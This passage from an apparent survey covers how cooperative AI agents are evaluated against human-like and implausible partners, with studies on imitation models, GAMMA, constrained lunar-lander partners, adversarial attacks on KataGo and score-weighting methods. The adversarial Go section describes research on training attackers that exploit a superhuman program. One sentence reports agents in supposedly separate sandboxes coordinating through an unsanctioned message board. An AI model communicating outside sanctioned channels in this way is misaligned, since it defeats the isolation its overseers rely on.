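The most direct way to get plausible partners is to copy people. Carroll and colleagues used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person did next in each recorded situation. They had only 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, so they gave the network 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the whole kitchen. The models sometimes got stuck, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

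Carroll and colleagues also removed very poor games before training, roughly those in which two people earned less than one could have earned alone. This made the models more competent but less representative of real players. Some of the excluded players may not have been trying, but an agent in public use would meet people like them.

Imitation models may help for reasons other than their realism. They act more randomly than self-play agents, so they may expose a focal agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should also have made agents more robust but didn't solve the problem. That is weak evidence, since their population had only three members. Later, fictitious co-play produced better partners for people without any human data.

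In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some support for human data in a more complicated kitchen, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Among the older methods, training with an imitation model gave the best results with real people, ahead of fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi.

A single imitation model still covers only some of the ways people play. Liang and colleagues therefore built a generator called GAMMA that can produce many partners. One network, the encoder, turns a recorded game $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$ that is meant to capture the player's style. Another network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action $a_t$ from $z$ and the player's history. Training them together means maximising

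$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve gives a usable new partner. The recorded games can come from people, trained agents or both.

To make human-like partners more common, Liang and colleagues encode a small set of human games, average the encodings to get $\bar z$, and draw new styles from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$. This builds plausibility weighting into the generator, so styles near the human average come up often and distant ones rarely, but none are ruled out.

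An average can be misleading if people fall into separate groups. Suppose half make onion soup and half make tomato soup, and one of the numbers in $z$ is −3 for the onion group and +3 for the tomato group. The average is 0, and fewer than 5% of draws land within one unit of either group. Most of the "human-like" partners would have a style that no person has. Liang and colleagues also adjust both networks to the human games, which may help. An evaluator should still compare the generated partners with individual people as well as with the average.

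In a study with 80 people recruited online, the agent trained with this human-weighted generator scored highest in both kitchens tested, 60% and 43% above the strongest older methods. It drew on simulated games, human games and the adjusted networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weighting alone contributed.

GAMMA also reproduces the gaps in its training data. CoMeDi's pool for the two-soup kitchen contained no partner who used tomatoes, so a generator trained on that pool never produced one, and the resulting agent did poorly with people. Liang and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". A tester may therefore judge a kind of partner implausible only because nobody recorded it.

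Realism can also come from human limits instead of human recordings. The lunar-lander partners in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* work this way. Simmons and colleagues gave each partner three delays, with averages based on research into human reaction times:

| Delay | Average for each partner |
|---|---|
| Seeing and deciding | 80 to 110 ms |
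| Pressing the control | 60 to 80 ms |
| Recovering before the next action | 120 to 150 ms |

The delays vary from moment to moment and are occasionally much longer, as in people. A partner also misses small changes in speed and tilt. It notices a change in speed only if the speed differs from the last value it noticed by at least 7% to 11% of that value, with a fixed minimum. Because the comparison is with the last noticed value, the partner eventually notices a slow drift.

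Each partner learns to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits and then controls only the side thrusters. Simmons and colleagues trained a focal agent with 45 such partners, and also used 45 partners each for fictitious co-play and population-based training. The partners in the final comparison were new to the agents, except that agents from a fourth method, which trains both players together, also met the partner they had trained with.

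The results so far are preliminary. The agent trained with constrained partners averaged 203 points with new partners of that kind and 267 with other kinds, while agents from the other methods did worse outside their own kind. This difference may not reflect better generalisation, because constrained partners are the hardest for every agent, which leaves an agent trained with them more room to improve with other kinds. With partners from families that neither agent being compared had trained with, the new agent scored 4.5 points less than the one from population-based training and 4.0 more than the one from fictitious co-play, and both differences could be due to chance. Practising with slow, inconsistent partners gave no clear advantage or disadvantage with competent ones, which counts against the worry about tuning.

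The partners are also only partly human-like. They were closer to people than ordinary agents were on 15 of 22 measures of play. But even with their added delay, the constrained partners corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286. They also didn't reproduce the full variation between people. All of them pursue the same reward, so the pool has no partner that is careless about the landing or wants to crash. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people, but nobody knows yet whether this training helps with human partners.

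Appearing human is a poor test of plausibility on its own. In an experiment in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people exchanged descriptions with a partner. GPT-5 passed for human with 59% of its partners when instructed to write briefly and use analogies, and with 12% without those instructions. Real people passed with 84%, and participants rated them higher than GPT-5 on every question about their partner. The realism grade in *PopGen* is an even less direct test, because a language model judges only a description. ZSC-Eval's limits on unusual behaviour also reflect what its designers considered reasonable.

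### When an absurd opponent finds a real weakness

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Almost any plausibility estimate would have given these opponents a weight near zero.

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo.
2. Have a new program, the *adversary*, play against the copy and learn only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
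3. When the adversary plans ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo, and move on to stronger ones as the adversary improves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to block the trick, they used the same procedure to train a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

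Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so a filter for competent opponents would have removed them from a pool. But the weakness is real. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Online players then found new versions of it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in use. KataGo's developer had been starting some of its practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary, and they accepted that this might weaken its ordinary play. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different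 type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The transformer program was also vulnerable to ring attacks, and the table shows some results for the other two.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
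| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more positions. After the nine rounds, the program could also beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Yet the elongated ring attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

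A fixed exotic opponent loses its value as a test once developers know about it. If an evaluator puts the original ring attack in a pool, a good score may only mean that the developer trained the agent against it. A better test is to train a new adversary against each agent, with the same budget each time. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to find an opponent that reliably wins, which doesn't require guessing how common such opponents are.

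They also ask whether the agent makes losing blunders that a person would avoid. This is a useful test for deciding which failures against implausible partners should count. KataGo's failure against the ring attack counts because amateurs can handle the same opponent. A partner that ends the game in the first round makes everyone fail, so it should get no weight in a comparison, however often it appears.

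The case for including implausible opponents is strongest when someone can gain from finding an agent's weakness. How often a trick was used in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will be used, because others will copy it if it works. When partners share the reward, as two cooks in a kitchen might, nobody has that incentive. In these cases, implausible partners matter mainly because usage can change, for example if a company opens a tool built for its staff to the public.

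Evaluators can also be wrong about what is possible. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* described how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate.

### Threshold, floor or separate scores

There are several ways to give ordinary partners most of the weight without ignoring the rest. A *threshold* leaves out every partner below a certain plausibility. A *floor* gives each type of partner a minimum weight. If $p_t$ is the expected share of type $t$, $T$ is the number of types and $\epsilon$ is the floor, one simple version is

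$$w_t = \epsilon + (1 - T\epsilon)\,p_t$$

With three types and a floor of 10%, the ordinary, unusual and exotic partners get 73%, 16.3% and 10.7% of the weight. The evaluator can also report scores with typical and exotic partners separately. The two agents from the start of the section get these scores under each option.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weights | 0.864 | 0.789 |
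| Threshold that leaves out exotic partners | 0.873 | 0.791 |
| Floor of 5% | 0.809 | 0.776 |
| Floor of 10% | 0.755 | 0.762 |
| Separate scores, typical and exotic | 0.873 and 0 | 0.791 and 0.6 |

The threshold hides A's complete failure and slightly raises its score. It suits routine comparisons where past use is well documented, failures do little harm and nobody gains by causing them. The evaluator should still list the partners it removed, because they may be real, like the poor players in Carroll and colleagues' recordings.

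A floor keeps exotic partners in the score, but the result is hard to interpret because it is neither the expected return in use nor the return with the worst partner. In this example the ranking changes at a floor of about 9%, so floors of 5% and 10% give different rankings, and nothing about the agents makes either floor the right choice. The effect of a floor also depends on the number of types. Splitting the exotic partners into three types would triple their total minimum weight, and with 20 types a floor of 5% would give every type the same weight regardless of plausibility.

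Floors are more useful during development, when a team needs one number to choose between versions and doesn't want to overlook rare partners. The 18% share in the Go experiments had a similar purpose in training. *PopGen* instead adjusts its training by difficulty, so that partners the agent handles badly come up more often.

Separate scores are best for deciding whether to release an agent or where to restrict it. A company could accept A for a kitchen with trained staff and choose B for one open to strangers. With separate scores, readers decide how much each group matters. An average within the exotic group can still hide a disastrous result with one partner, so that group also needs a list of individual results.

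A combined average can hide differences between agents, as in the lunar-lander results. Across all four kinds of partner, agents had similar average scores, with 251 points for those trained with constrained partners, 252 for population-based training and 244 for fictitious co-play. When tested only with constrained partners, the agent that had trained with that kind scored about 21 points more than the fictitious co-play agent, though this lead is uncertain (95% interval 0.1 to 43.7).

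Whichever method an evaluator chooses, the number of matches with each group doesn't have to be proportional to its weight. If 300 matches follow the expected shares, only three involve exotic partners, and an agent that fails in 30% of matches with such partners will show no failure about a third of the time. Playing 100 matches with each group makes the standard error of the score with ordinary partners about 1.6 times as large, but gives a usable estimate for the exotic group. The evaluator can then weight the three averages by 90%, 9% and 1%, and anyone who disagrees with those weights can recalculate the score without running more matches.
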